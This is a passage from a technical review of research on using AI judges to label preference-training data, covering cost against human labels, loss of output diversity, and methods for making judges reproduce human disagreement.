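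Banerjee and colleagues compared human data with their 32-vote datasets at equal cost. They put the price of a human-labelled pair at $1.30, so $1,000 bought 769 human pairs or about 98,000 AI-judged conversation pairs. With each dataset, they trained three open base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B). They first trained the models to imitate the chosen responses, then applied DPO with β at 0.1. For 2,048 test prompts, gpt-oss-20b compared each model's response with the one people had chosen in the original data.

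AI-judged data matched or beat human data at every budget up to $1,000. Most of the gain came from the first few hundred dollars. At $1,000, Olmo's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4%, and the share of its responses that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%.

With far more money spent on it ($13,000 for 10,000 pairs), the best human dataset beat the best result from AI-judged data on helpfulness for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo. Human data never matched AI-judged data on summaries, where Llama's best win rate was 59% with human data and 72% with AI-judged data. Spending $13,000 on a mixture of the two gave only 52% to 56%.

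Quantity alone does not explain the gap on summaries. The first $100 bought about 5,200 AI-judged summary pairs and produced most of the improvement, while 10,000 human-judged pairs fell short of the AI-judged peak. One possible reason is that the evaluating judge and the labelling judge, Qwen-3-32B, have biases in common that people don't share. Another is that the AI-judged responses were better examples to imitate.

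Banerjee and colleagues suspect that the AI-judged curve flattens because a single small model wrote every response and a single judge labelled every pair, so extra pairs add less and less new information. If they are right, the plateau is an indirect sign of narrow data. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the model that wrote the responses from that of the judge, and nobody measured how varied the trained models' answers were. Measuring this now would not isolate the effect of the labels, because the models had been trained to imitate different texts before DPO.

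The human datasets also differed greatly from one another. Models trained on the Stanford Human Preferences data, whose labels were inferred from Reddit scores, did worse than the untrained models in all three families. A fair test of AI judging therefore has to specify which people the AI is replacing and how they gave their preferences.

### Feedback from simulated Democrats and Republicans

Törnberg and colleagues came closest to changing only the labeller. In each run, they trained two copies of a model with DPO, using the same 500 political survey questions and the same eight candidate answers per question. One copy received feedback from an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other from an audience of 90% Republicans and 10% Democrats.

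The researchers simulated Democratic and Republican raters for this experiment instead of recruiting real ones. They used OpinionQA, a dataset of Americans' answers to Pew Research Center surveys. To make a label, a script drew a party at random from the audience mix, chose the candidate answer with the most support in that party, and rejected the one with the least. Every simulated Democrat therefore preferred the same answer to a question, however many real Democrats disagreed. This removed all disagreement within each party before training started, much as a majority label would.

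The researchers then tested the copies on 160 new questions, selected because the parties' answers differed most. The two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave different answers on 40.9% of the questions, compared with 20.6% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1% for Mistral-7B. In all five runs for each model, the copy with mostly Democratic feedback gave answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats.

These percentages probably include some random variation, which the main experiment couldn't measure because it had no pair of copies trained on the same feedback mix. A smaller test with Qwen2.5-0.5B gives an idea of how much. Its copies differed on 31.9% of questions when each learned from its own audience, and on 3.8% when both learned from feedback pooled across the whole survey population. The researchers ran each condition only once. The differences were also much smaller with gentler training,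 at 3.1% of questions for copies of the larger Qwen model and 3.8% for copies of Mistral.

The experiment shows that the choice of raters can change a model's answers even when the questions and candidate responses stay the same. The effect of pooling also suggests that models could become more alike if many developers use the same AI judge, because the models would all learn from one set of preferences. This is an inference, as nobody has run the experiment with an AI judge.

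Pooling models doesn't make any single model's answers more varied. Two models that always give the majority's answer never disagree with each other or give the minority's answer. Törnberg and colleagues compared one answer per question from each model, so their results don't show how often a model would give a different answer if asked again.

### Human labels can narrow outputs too

Kirk and colleagues showed in 2023 that training on human preferences can make a model's outputs less varied. They trained LLaMA-7B to summarize Reddit posts, using about 64,000 human comparisons. They sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts from the model both before and after reinforcement learning. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) uses the same sampling procedure.

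After reinforcement learning, the summaries of a post were much more alike in wording and meaning. A third measure, based on how often sentences contradict or imply one another, showed no meaningful difference. It is arguably the closest of the three to a measure of opinion, but summaries of a single post are unlikely to contradict each other. Early tests on models that follow general instructions also showed no meaningful differences in diversity. Kirk and colleagues suspected their measures, which suit short texts, failed on longer answers.

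The theory gives one reason to expect training on human labels to narrow a model's outputs. Kirk and colleagues set β at 0.05, and at that value the theory predicts that a 60/40 split in preferences would become 99.97% to 0.03% in a fully trained model, which is close to preference collapse. But the theory also predicts that a stronger KL penalty should restore variety, and in their experiment it reduced variety further. The cause is unclear, but the result is a reason not to treat the formula as a forecast for real training runs.

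Human raters may also favour conventional answers. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this "typicality bias" and explain it by citing psychological findings that people like text that is familiar and easy to process. They analysed 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2, in which raters had scored both responses equally for correctness. A response that was one standard deviation more predictable to a base model (one trained only to predict text) had 42% to 47% higher odds of being rated more helpful. The regression did not adjust for length, so part of this association may reflect a preference for longer responses, whose words are often easier to predict on average.

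To show how the bias affects training, they split the reward into an answer's true quality and a bonus for being probable under the reference model. If α is the size of the bonus, the best solution to the standard objective becomes

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

Without the bonus, the exponent is 1. Any positive α raises the exponent above 1, so among equally good answers the model concentrates on those it already gave most often.

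The HelpSteer estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on the base model. They are based on the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, so they can't be used in it directly. Doing so with 0.57 and a β of 0.1 would give an exponent of 6.7, whereas the corresponding exponent for two responses of 100 tokens each is only about 1.06.

The bias could still have a large effect on which kinds of answer a model gives. Suppose a model gives two equally good kinds of answer equally often, and raters prefer the more conventional kind about 59% of the time (odds of 1.42 to 1). At β = 0.1, the fully trained model would give the conventional kind 97% of the time.

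Zhang, Yu and colleagues also compared human and AI labels on this point, which is rare. They sampled 2,500 response pairs from each of four datasets and used five base models to measure how often the preferred response was the more predictable one.

| Dataset | Who labelled it | Preferred response was more predictable |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI TL;DR (summaries) | People | 51.6% to 56.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 56.2% to 60.8% |
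| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 57.5% to 60.2% |
| Skywork Preference | People and AI | 58.8% to 61.7% |

GPT-4's labels in UltraFeedback favoured predictable text about as much as the human labels in HelpSteer2 did. The two human datasets differed from each other more than HelpSteer2 differed from UltraFeedback. The datasets contain different prompts and responses, and this count did not control for correctness, so it can't show how people and GPT-4 would compare on the same pairs. But it gives no sign that AI judges are much more conventional than people.

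A judge could still have learned to prefer predictable text from its own training. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) tested this on the OLMo-2 and Zephyr models and found that training made their writing more predictable but hardly changed their preference for predictable writing. Many of these models were poor judges, so the result is weak evidence about better ones. Most of the trained versions tended to pick whichever text came first, and one version of Zephyr preferred stories with scrambled text 60% of the time.

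### Variety lost before preference training

Models lose some output diversity before training on preference pairs begins. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two related models, Think and Instruct, through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. After supervised fine-tuning, Think had lost an average of 62% of the base model's diversity, and Instruct had lost 38%. DPO then removed more diversity from Instruct than from Think, which had less diversity left.

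The paper links Think's larger loss of diversity to training answers from only two teacher models. Instruct started from the Think model and recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity, probably because its training answers came from more sources. So supervised fine-tuning does not have to narrow a model's outputs. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that fine-tuning can leave outputs either less or more varied than the data the model imitates, depending on the model and dataset.

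Training a model to imitate answers written by another model can make its outputs less varied, even if people label all the preference pairs. Recipes such as LLM-jp-4's make this effect hard to separate from the judge's, because the same model wrote most of the supervised answers and later judged the preference pairs. Researchers who compared only the finished models could easily blame the judge for a loss of variety that supervised training had caused.

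### How alike current models' answers are

Jiang and colleagues, who also collected the Infinity-Chat ratings, measured repetition in trained models. They had 25 models answer 100 open-ended prompts 50 times each. They used an embedding model to convert each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculated how similar these lists were, with 1 meaning identical. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's 50 responses to a prompt was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen wrote the same motto for a social media page, word for word.

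Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute three of the original paper's claims. The best-known claim is that responses to a request for a metaphor about time fall into two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new responses from 15 models and found a river in 80.5% of them and a weaver in 13.6%. The weaver was less common than a sculptor or a pickpocket. (Some responses offered several metaphors.) In 2,150 of the original responses, rivers appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. The responses were therefore concentrated on one metaphor, with a long list of rare ones, rather than split into two clusters. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

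Schaeffer and colleagues also object to Jiang and colleagues' baseline, which was the similarity of randomly paired responses, 0.1 to 0.2. Most of those pairs answer unrelated prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared responses that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% exceeded 0.8. Much of the similarity that Jiang and colleagues measured therefore comes from answering the same question in a similar style.

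The last dispute is over how to make responses more varied. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p, a sampling method meant to add variety, but 61.2% of response pairs still had similarity scores above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues say Jiang's team concluded from this that developers need to change how they train models. They showed that rewording the prompt, for example by telling the model it is a poet known for startling imagery, made responses less similar. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable responses fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of different ideas did not rise significantly, and the share of unclassifiable responses roughly doubled, so part of the gain in variety may come from more unusual wording.

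*Verbalized Sampling* also reports gains, though on a different measure. Prompting a model for several answers, with a probability for each, made its creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. Both results suggest that models can still produce answers they rarely give by default. But most users ask a question once in plain words, so the default has more effect on what they read.

Another version of Jiang and colleagues' paper is worded more cautiously than the one Schaeffer and colleagues quote. It describes the two clusters as visually prominent regions of a plot, says the random pairs are not a matched baseline, and presents training as part of a broader solution.

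The reanalysis by Schaeffer and colleagues still found repetition. It reproduced the average similarity within a model, 0.805, and the original same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. It is unknown whether human answers would be less repetitive. "Time is a river" is a very old metaphor, and many in a group of 50 people might well choose it. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but discarded them because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

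None of this shows what AI judging contributed. The models differ in their pretraining text, supervised answers, preference data and training methods, and developers disclose little about any of these. Labels from the same few judges could make different companies' models more alike, but so could shared web text or training on answers written by one another's models. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open.

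### How evaluation can penalize variety

AI judges also help decide which trained models count as improvements, usually by win rate, which doesn't reward variety. In the earlier example of a population divided 60/40 between answers A and B, suppose one model always gives A and another matches the population's split. A judge that always prefers A, and tosses a coin when both models give the same answer, would prefer the uniform model in 70% of comparisons (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5). Randomly chosen people would prefer it in 54% (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5). A developer who selects models by win rate will therefore tend to choose the narrower one with either kind of evaluator, but more reliably with the AI judge.

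Sai Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) report a possible case in *PolyAlign*. They wanted models to write as people do in each setting, instead of using one assistant style everywhere. Their method, HDPO, adds a penalty to DPO for responses whose linguistic features fall outside the usual human range for the setting. Human raters scored HDPO highest of five methods, with an average of 4.81 out of 5 in English, compared with 4.50 for ordinary supervised fine-tuning and 3.30 for DPO.

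The two AI judges disagreed about HDPO. Llama-3.3-70B rated it close to the supervised methods, while Qwen3-30B gave it much lower marks for usefulness and matching human responses. Sai Teja and colleagues suggest that judges may favour responses that resemble a single reference answer or a familiar assistant style, even when other responses suit the setting just as well. The grading instructions may have encouraged this, since one of the eight criteria was agreement with the reference. But both judges used the same criteria, so the instructions alone don't explain why only Qwen rated HDPO much lower.

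The low marks Qwen gave for matching human responses may also have been partly correct. An automatic comparison of the generated and human texts placed HDPO below ordinary supervised fine-tuning for all four models in both languages. The human raters had scored how useful and natural single responses were, not how closely they matched human ones. PolyAlign is good evidence that the choice of judge can change how a method ranks, but weaker evidence that the judge was penalizing variety.

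AI judges do better when asked about variety itself. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025), people and an AI judge compared sets of four responses from two models and agreed on most prompts about which set was more diverse. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* found that on measures such as the range of genres and tones, a judge agreed with the combined human verdict slightly more often than people agreed with one another. A combined verdict is easier to match than a single person's, so the judge was not necessarily better at judging variety than the people were. Developers could use such a judge to check variety alongside quality if they show it several responses to the same prompt at once.

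## Attempts to make AI judges reproduce human disagreement

Developers asked most of the AI judges described so far to pick a winner or give a score. The judges' labels may lose human disagreement because developers ask for a single verdict, not because the verdict comes from a machine. If so, a judge trained to predict how people would split should lose much less of that disagreement.

### A pool of judges with added noise

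In an early attempt, *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) used AI judges as a cheap substitute for human raters, so that researchers could test training methods before paying people. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with human raters about as often as the raters agreed with each other (65% against 66%), but its votes varied too little. A fourth GPT-4 vote differed from the majority of the first three about 10% of the time, compared with 35% for people.

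The researchers therefore built a pool of 13 simulated annotators from different models, prompt formats and examples, which raised the figure to 26%. Randomly flipping a quarter of the labels raised it to 43%. Models trained with human labels improved up to a point, then got worse with further training as they exploited errors in the reward model. Labels from the noisy pool reproduced this decline, but labels from the single GPT-4 judge did not.

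Randomly flipping a judge's labels can reproduce the average level of human disagreement without reproducing which pairs people disagree about. In the earlier imaginary dataset, half the pairs divide people 60/40 and half 90/10, so the average minority share is 25%. If a judge always picks the more popular response, flipping 25% of its labels matches that average. But every pair then looks like a 75/25 split, with 15 percentage points too few dissenters on the contested pairs and 15 too many on the others.

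The flips also don't reflect consistent preferences. A person who likes short answers will disagree with the majority on many similar pairs, whereas a random flip on one pair is unrelated to a flip on the next. The 13 simulated annotators differ in consistent ways, but nothing connects those differences to the ones among people.

Adding noise to the judge's labels also does little to vary a trained model's answers. If the judge always picks A and a quarter of its labels are flipped, 75% of the labels still favour A. At β = 0.1, a fully trained model would then give A 99.998% of the time.

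Dubois and colleagues also asked people to compare the trained models' answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The model trained on the noisy pool won 43% of comparisons, about the same as before training (44%). The one trained on the single GPT-4 judge won 50%, so the researchers recommend a consistent judge for models that people will use. The model trained on human labels won 55%, even though those labels varied far more than GPT-4's. Variation is therefore not harmful in itself, but the comparison favoured this model because the same kind of raters supplied its labels and judged its answers.

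### Judges trained to predict the split

A more direct approach is to train the judge to state what share of people would prefer each response. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, did this in two ways. When several votes per pair were available, they trained the judge to write out the average vote. When there was only one, they used reinforcement learning with the reward

$$R = 1 - (p - y)^2$$

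where p is the judge's stated probability that a person prefers A, and y is 1 if the person did and 0 otherwise. If 60% of people prefer A, a judge that states 100% earns 0.60 on average, and one that states 60% earns 0.76. In general, the average reward is highest when p equals the true share. Selecting judges by agreement has the opposite effect.

A single vote on a pair doesn't show how people divide on it, so the judge has to learn this from many similar pairs on which people voted differently. Li and colleagues gave both methods 50,000 votes, covering 50,000 pairs for reinforcement learning and 5,000 pairs for supervised training. The table shows the mean squared error of the predicted vote shares on new pairs.

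| Method | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's own probabilities for "A" and "B" | 0.116 | 0.178 |
| The same, with temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.117 |
| Supervised training, ten votes per pair | 0.097 | 0.114 |
| Reinforcement learning, one vote per pair | 0.076 | 0.089 |

Temperature scaling uses one fitted number to flatten or sharpen all of a judge's probabilities. On Gemma, it did better than supervised training. Reinforcement learning did best on both models, which Li and colleagues attribute to the wider range of prompts. But their comparison changed both the training method and the data, so it can't establish that one vote on each of many pairs is better than ten votes on each of a few. Even the best result, 0.076, means a typical error of about 28 percentage points.

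The votes in this experiment came from a Gemini model that took on randomly chosen personas, not from people. The results therefore show that a judge can learn a distribution of votes, but not that it can learn the distribution of human votes. In the only test on human ratings, the trained Gemma judge agreed with the majority of three experts on 73.2% of pairs, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were almost equal (0.622 and 0.618). Neither measure shows how well a judge predicts the minority's share.

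Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, used real human ratings. (The conference version has the title *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025).) Their loss has two parts:

$$w\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) \;-\; (1-w)\log q(\text{majority label})$$

Here p is the distribution of human answers and q is the judge's. The KL term becomes large when the judge gives little probability to an answer that many people chose. If people split 60/40, the term is 1.18 for a judge that predicts 99/1 and 0.02 for one that predicts 70/30.

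The second term rewards the majority label and is meant to stabilize training, but it also shifts predictions toward the majority. At the best setting of w, about 0.8, the prediction that minimizes the loss for a 60/40 population is 68/32. Removing the term barely changed the results for Qwen2.5-7B, so on that model it had little benefit to offset the eight-point shift.

Five ratings are only a rough sample of a population, so the researchers also trained the judge on altered versions of p. For each item, they used the distribution close to the observed one that the judge predicted worst. This lowered the KL divergence further, with the largest drop on the chatbot preferences in MT-Bench, from 0.83 to 0.68.

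| KL divergence from human answers, Qwen2.5-7B | Sentence pairs (SNLI) | Chatbot preferences (MT-Bench) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge | 2.08 | 3.36 |
| Trained on majority labels | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Trained on distributions | 0.31 | 0.68 |

On MT-Bench, majority labels alone produced 94% of the improvement. One reason may be that the benchmark guarantees only one human vote per pair, so many of its "distributions" could be single votes. Distributions added more on SNLI, where five people labelled each item, and that result is better evidence that the method learns about disagreement.

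### Corrections to an unchanged judge

Developers can also correct the judge's output without changing the judge, most simply by temperature scaling. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, points out that the usual way of fitting the temperature assumes one right answer per item. Fitting it to human vote shares avoids that assumption, but on preference pairs a single temperature cannot change which response the judge favours or how the pairs rank by confidence. If the judge is very confident on a pair that divides people, it will still be more confident there than on pairs where it was less confident before scaling.

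*Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) instead maps each label the judge can give to the labels people gave. This helps when a judge uses a scale differently from people, as in a translation task where the AI judges used mostly the highest grades. *Post-hoc Alignment of LLM-Judges to Human Judgment Distribution* (Steindl, Voskarides and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate method. It sorts items into three groups by how uncertain the judge is, then trains a small network for each group to convert the judge's probabilities into human ones.

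Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*, change the judge's internal state instead of its output. As a language model processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, the hidden state, which the next layer takes as input. Their method adds a correction at one layer and lets the remaining layers run as usual:

$$h' = h + V a(x)$$

V contains a few fixed directions, usually eight, and a(x) sets how far to move along each one for item x. A small linear model computes a(x) from the hidden state and the judge's original ratings. Training adjusts only V and this small model. On rating scales, the loss compares cumulative probabilities, so predicting a 4 when a rater gave a 5 gives a smaller loss than predicting a 1.

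The comparison of the methods used 14 sets of human ratings, with Qwen2.5-7B as the judge. The table gives the Jensen-Shannon distance between predicted and human distributions, which is 0 for a perfect match and 0.83 for no overlap. Dirichlet calibration uses the probabilities of all the ratings to correct each one.

| Method | HelpSteer2 helpfulness | HelpSteer3 code preferences | Sentence pairs, 100 raters | Mean of 14 |
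|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged judge | 0.542 | 0.641 | 0.371 | 0.565 |
| Temperature scaling on human shares | 0.469 | 0.608 | 0.220 | 0.476 |
| Steindl and colleagues (best version) | 0.450 | 0.582 | 0.221 | 0.396 |
| Label-to-label mapping | 0.453 | 0.601 | 0.253 | 0.393 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.448 | 0.576 | 0.214 | 0.377 |
| Human-Residual Steering | 0.432 | 0.546 | 0.198 | 0.352 |
| Retraining the judge on distributions | 0.417 | 0.519 | 0.184 | 0.338 |

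Lyu and colleagues rebuilt the method of Steindl and colleagues without the original code and used token probabilities instead of stated ones, so the original may do better. The last row shows their version of the method by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, which comes closest to the human ratings but trains about 88 times as many parameters as the internal correction.

The label-to-label mapping predicts the same human distribution for every item the judge gives the same label, so it cannot identify which of those items divide people. It still achieves about four-fifths of the improvement that Human-Residual Steering does. Most of Human-Residual Steering's improvement therefore seems to come from learning how people's ratings are typically distributed, rather than from recognizing contested items.

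In a further test, the researchers calculated the best internal correction for each item from that item's own human ratings, which reduced the mean distance to 0.179. The learned correction achieves 55% of that reduction. An unchanged judge can therefore express human distributions well when given the right correction, but predicting that correction for a new item is much harder. Much of the loss in ordinary use comes from how developers use judges, and the rest comes from what these judges fail to predict about people.

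Small samples also inflate these distances. With three raters per pair, as in HelpSteer3, even a perfect prediction of a 60/40 split would be 0.20 away from the observed votes on average, and this distance is usually larger when raters have six options.

These methods aim to reproduce the distribution of human judgments, but better distributions can also improve predicted averages. On HelpSteer2, the internal correction raised the judge's rank correlation with the average human rating from 0.30 to 0.50. Other corrections aim only at a central value. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) assume a single underlying human score for each response and model how the AI judge departs from it. This can remove biases such as a preference for long answers, but a single score cannot represent disagreement between people.

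### Judges that imitate one person

A predicted 60/40 split doesn't show which raters are in the 40%. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tries to imitate individual raters, which would make it possible to track a minority's preferences across pairs of responses. The study collected 4,200 judgments from 32 trained annotators, who compared responses from the HH-RLHF data for helpfulness or harmlessness and could answer "neutral".

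The method predicts a person's next judgment by putting up to eight of their earlier ones in the judge's prompt. The judge first predicts whether the person has a preference, and then which response they prefer. Some versions also include a log of the person's clicks and reading times, or a transcript in which the person explained each choice while watching a replay of it. The researchers drew examples from 40 judgments per person and tested the method on 60 others.

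The best consistent set-up, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight explained judgments, raised accuracy by 9.9 points on harmlessness, from 48.2% to 58.1%, and by 5.8 points on helpfulness, from 50.0% to 55.8%. The average gain across all 64 combinations of model, number of examples and type of information was only 2.8 points on harmlessness and 1.4 on helpfulness. Explanations were the most helpful type of information, and interface logs often made predictions worse.

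Some of the gain is specific to the person. Examples from the person being predicted beat examples from someone else by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness. But the method did not significantly beat a rule that ignores the responses and always guesses the person's most common answer. If a person is often neutral, a judge can easily match them this way without learning anything about their values.

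The method did worst when an annotator disagreed with the consensus, predicting their exact answer 36.7% of the time on harmlessness and 36.0% on helpfulness. Always predicting the consensus would score zero on these cases, as He and colleagues note, but guessing at random among the three answers would score 33.3%. The annotators who disagreed with the consensus most often were the hardest to imitate. A panel of individuals simulated with the method as tested would probably reproduce common tastes better than unusual ones.

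### Using predicted disagreement in training

The simplest way to use a predicted split is as a soft label. If the judge predicts that a share s of people prefer A, the loss for the pair is

$$-s \log P(A \text{ over } B) - (1-s)\log P(B \text{ over } A)$$

On average, this is the same as labelling each pair with the vote of one randomly chosen person. It also removes the incentive to treat a single vote as unanimous. But the training objective still exaggerates the split. Even if the judge predicted the 60/40 split in the example perfectly, B would make up only 1.7% of the outputs at β = 0.1. A better judge therefore has to be paired with a training method that preserves proportions, such as preference matching.

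A soft label of 0.5 also doesn't distinguish indifference from opposing preferences. TODO, a method by Guo and colleagues, adds a third label for ties. It doesn't update the model when a tied pair already has equal scores. When a pair with a clear winner has equal scores, its update is about 24% stronger than DPO's because the winner must lead by a margin.

TODO accounts for indifference but not for opposing preferences. Its margin for ties is the same for every pair, so two responses with equal scores have the same chance of a tie whether everyone considers them equal or half the population firmly prefers one and half the other. The reward models that predict a mean and a spread for each response can distinguish these cases. The UltraFeedback data used to train TODO also reflected GPT-4's indifference rather than people's.

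Debiased DPO, by Xia and colleagues, combines a large AI-judged dataset with a small human-labelled one. The AI judge also labels the human pairs, which provides an estimate of its bias:

$$L = L_{\text{AI set}}^{\text{AI labels}} - \left(L_{\text{human set}}^{\text{AI labels}} - L_{\text{human set}}^{\text{human labels}}\right)$$

Suppose the judge always picks A, while only 60% of the human labels favor A. The term in brackets is then 40 percentage points, and subtracting it lowers A's effective share of the labels from 100% to 60%. If a different model wrote the responses in the human set, the method reweights those pairs to compensate. The method targets the share of the whole population that prefers each response, so it still combines groups with opposite tastes into one figure.

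The set of human labels can be small only if the judge usually agrees with them. In Xia and colleagues' error bound, n human labels count as roughly n/ν labels, where ν is how often the judge disagrees with a human label. At 5% disagreement, each human label counts as about 20. But if 60% of people prefer response A and the judge always picks A, it disagrees with 40% of people, and each label counts as 2.5. The judge therefore replaces the fewest human labels on contested prompts.

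A second method, debiased identity preference optimization, drops the Bradley-Terry formula and maximizes the probability that a person prefers the new model's response to the reference model's. The result is less extreme than DPO's at the same β. In the 60/40 example with an even reference and β = 0.1, the model would give A 73% of the time, compared with 98.3% under DPO. But the method still maximizes an average, and at β = 0.01 A's share rises to 99.995%.

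In their experiments, Xia and colleagues made the "AI" labels by flipping 40% of the correct ones at random, then restored the correct label on a fifth of the pairs. On a task of writing positive film reviews, debiased DPO beat the starting model in 93.3% of comparisons, against 83.9% for ordinary DPO on the mixed labels and 96.1% with every label correct. The "human" labels in this task also came from a model, GPT-4o mini. Random flips weaken every preference but don't favour one kind of answer, so the experiments did not test a judge that consistently overrules a minority.

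### The need for ratings from the right people

The methods that aim at human opinion all depend on human labels, and the amounts vary widely.

| Study | What the method tries to match | Human labels used to fit it |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Votes of a model with varied personas | None |
| Chen, Zhang and colleagues | Human distribution | About 40,000 for a set of sentence pairs |
| Lyu and colleagues | Human distribution | About 48,000 for HelpSteer2 |
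| He and colleagues | One person's judgments | A pool of 40 per person |
| Xia and colleagues | Population's share for each response | A fifth of all pairs (partly simulated) |
| Guo and colleagues | Ties in the training data | None for UltraFeedback |

Chen, Zhang and colleagues say that suitable data is scarce, and the ratings that do exist need checking. Lyu and colleagues left out the crowd ratings in SummEval, a set of rated summaries, after finding that all five ratings were identical copies in 807 of 1,600 records. A judge fitted to those ratings would have learned that people agree more often than they do.

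Dirichlet calibration can work nearly as well with less training data. With 100 training items from each of three benchmarks, it scored within 0.011 of its full-data result, though the researchers used extra ratings to choose settings. This fits the earlier finding that most of the gain comes from learning people's general rating habits, which takes few examples.

The gains only partly carry over to new tasks. Lyu and colleagues fitted each method on one of seven benchmarks and tested it on the others. The unchanged judge's average error was 1.096.

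| Method | Fitted on the same benchmark | Fitted on another | Share of the gain that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.489 | 0.732 | 60% |
| Retraining on distributions | 0.450 | 0.786 | 48% |
| Human-Residual Steering | 0.473 | 0.850 | 39% |

The simplest method transferred best, and corrections learned on HelpSteer2 made the judge worse on several qualities of summaries. Success at imitating individuals didn't transfer well either. Among the ten people who did both of He and colleagues' tasks, how easy someone was to imitate on one task hardly predicted how easy they were to imitate on the other.

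None of these studies fitted a judge to one country or social group and tested it on another. He and colleagues came closest when they used examples from the wrong person. Accuracy was 45.0% on harmlessness and 47.1% on helpfulness, no better than the plain judge's 45.2% and 49.6% on a slightly larger set of items. HelpSteer2's raters all lived in the United States, so there is little reason to assume that a judge fitted to their ratings would predict how opinions split among people in India.

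A corrected judge can still supplement human ratings. When people rated 10% of the items in HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, adding the corrected judge's predictions improved the precision of estimates of the population's views as much as collecting 38% to 39% more human ratings would have. The uncorrected judge added little and sometimes made the estimates worse.

Nobody appears to have measured how any of these methods affects the diversity of a trained model's outputs. Dubois and colleagues and Xia and colleagues trained language models but measured win rates, while the studies of distribution-trained and corrected judges tested only the judges' predictions. Sai Teja and colleagues trained models to stay within the range of human writing, but did not correct a judge's labels. To test the effect directly, researchers could repeat the experiment with three sets of labels described earlier, add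 a copy of the model trained on a distributional judge's soft labels, and count how often each copy gives the minority's answer.
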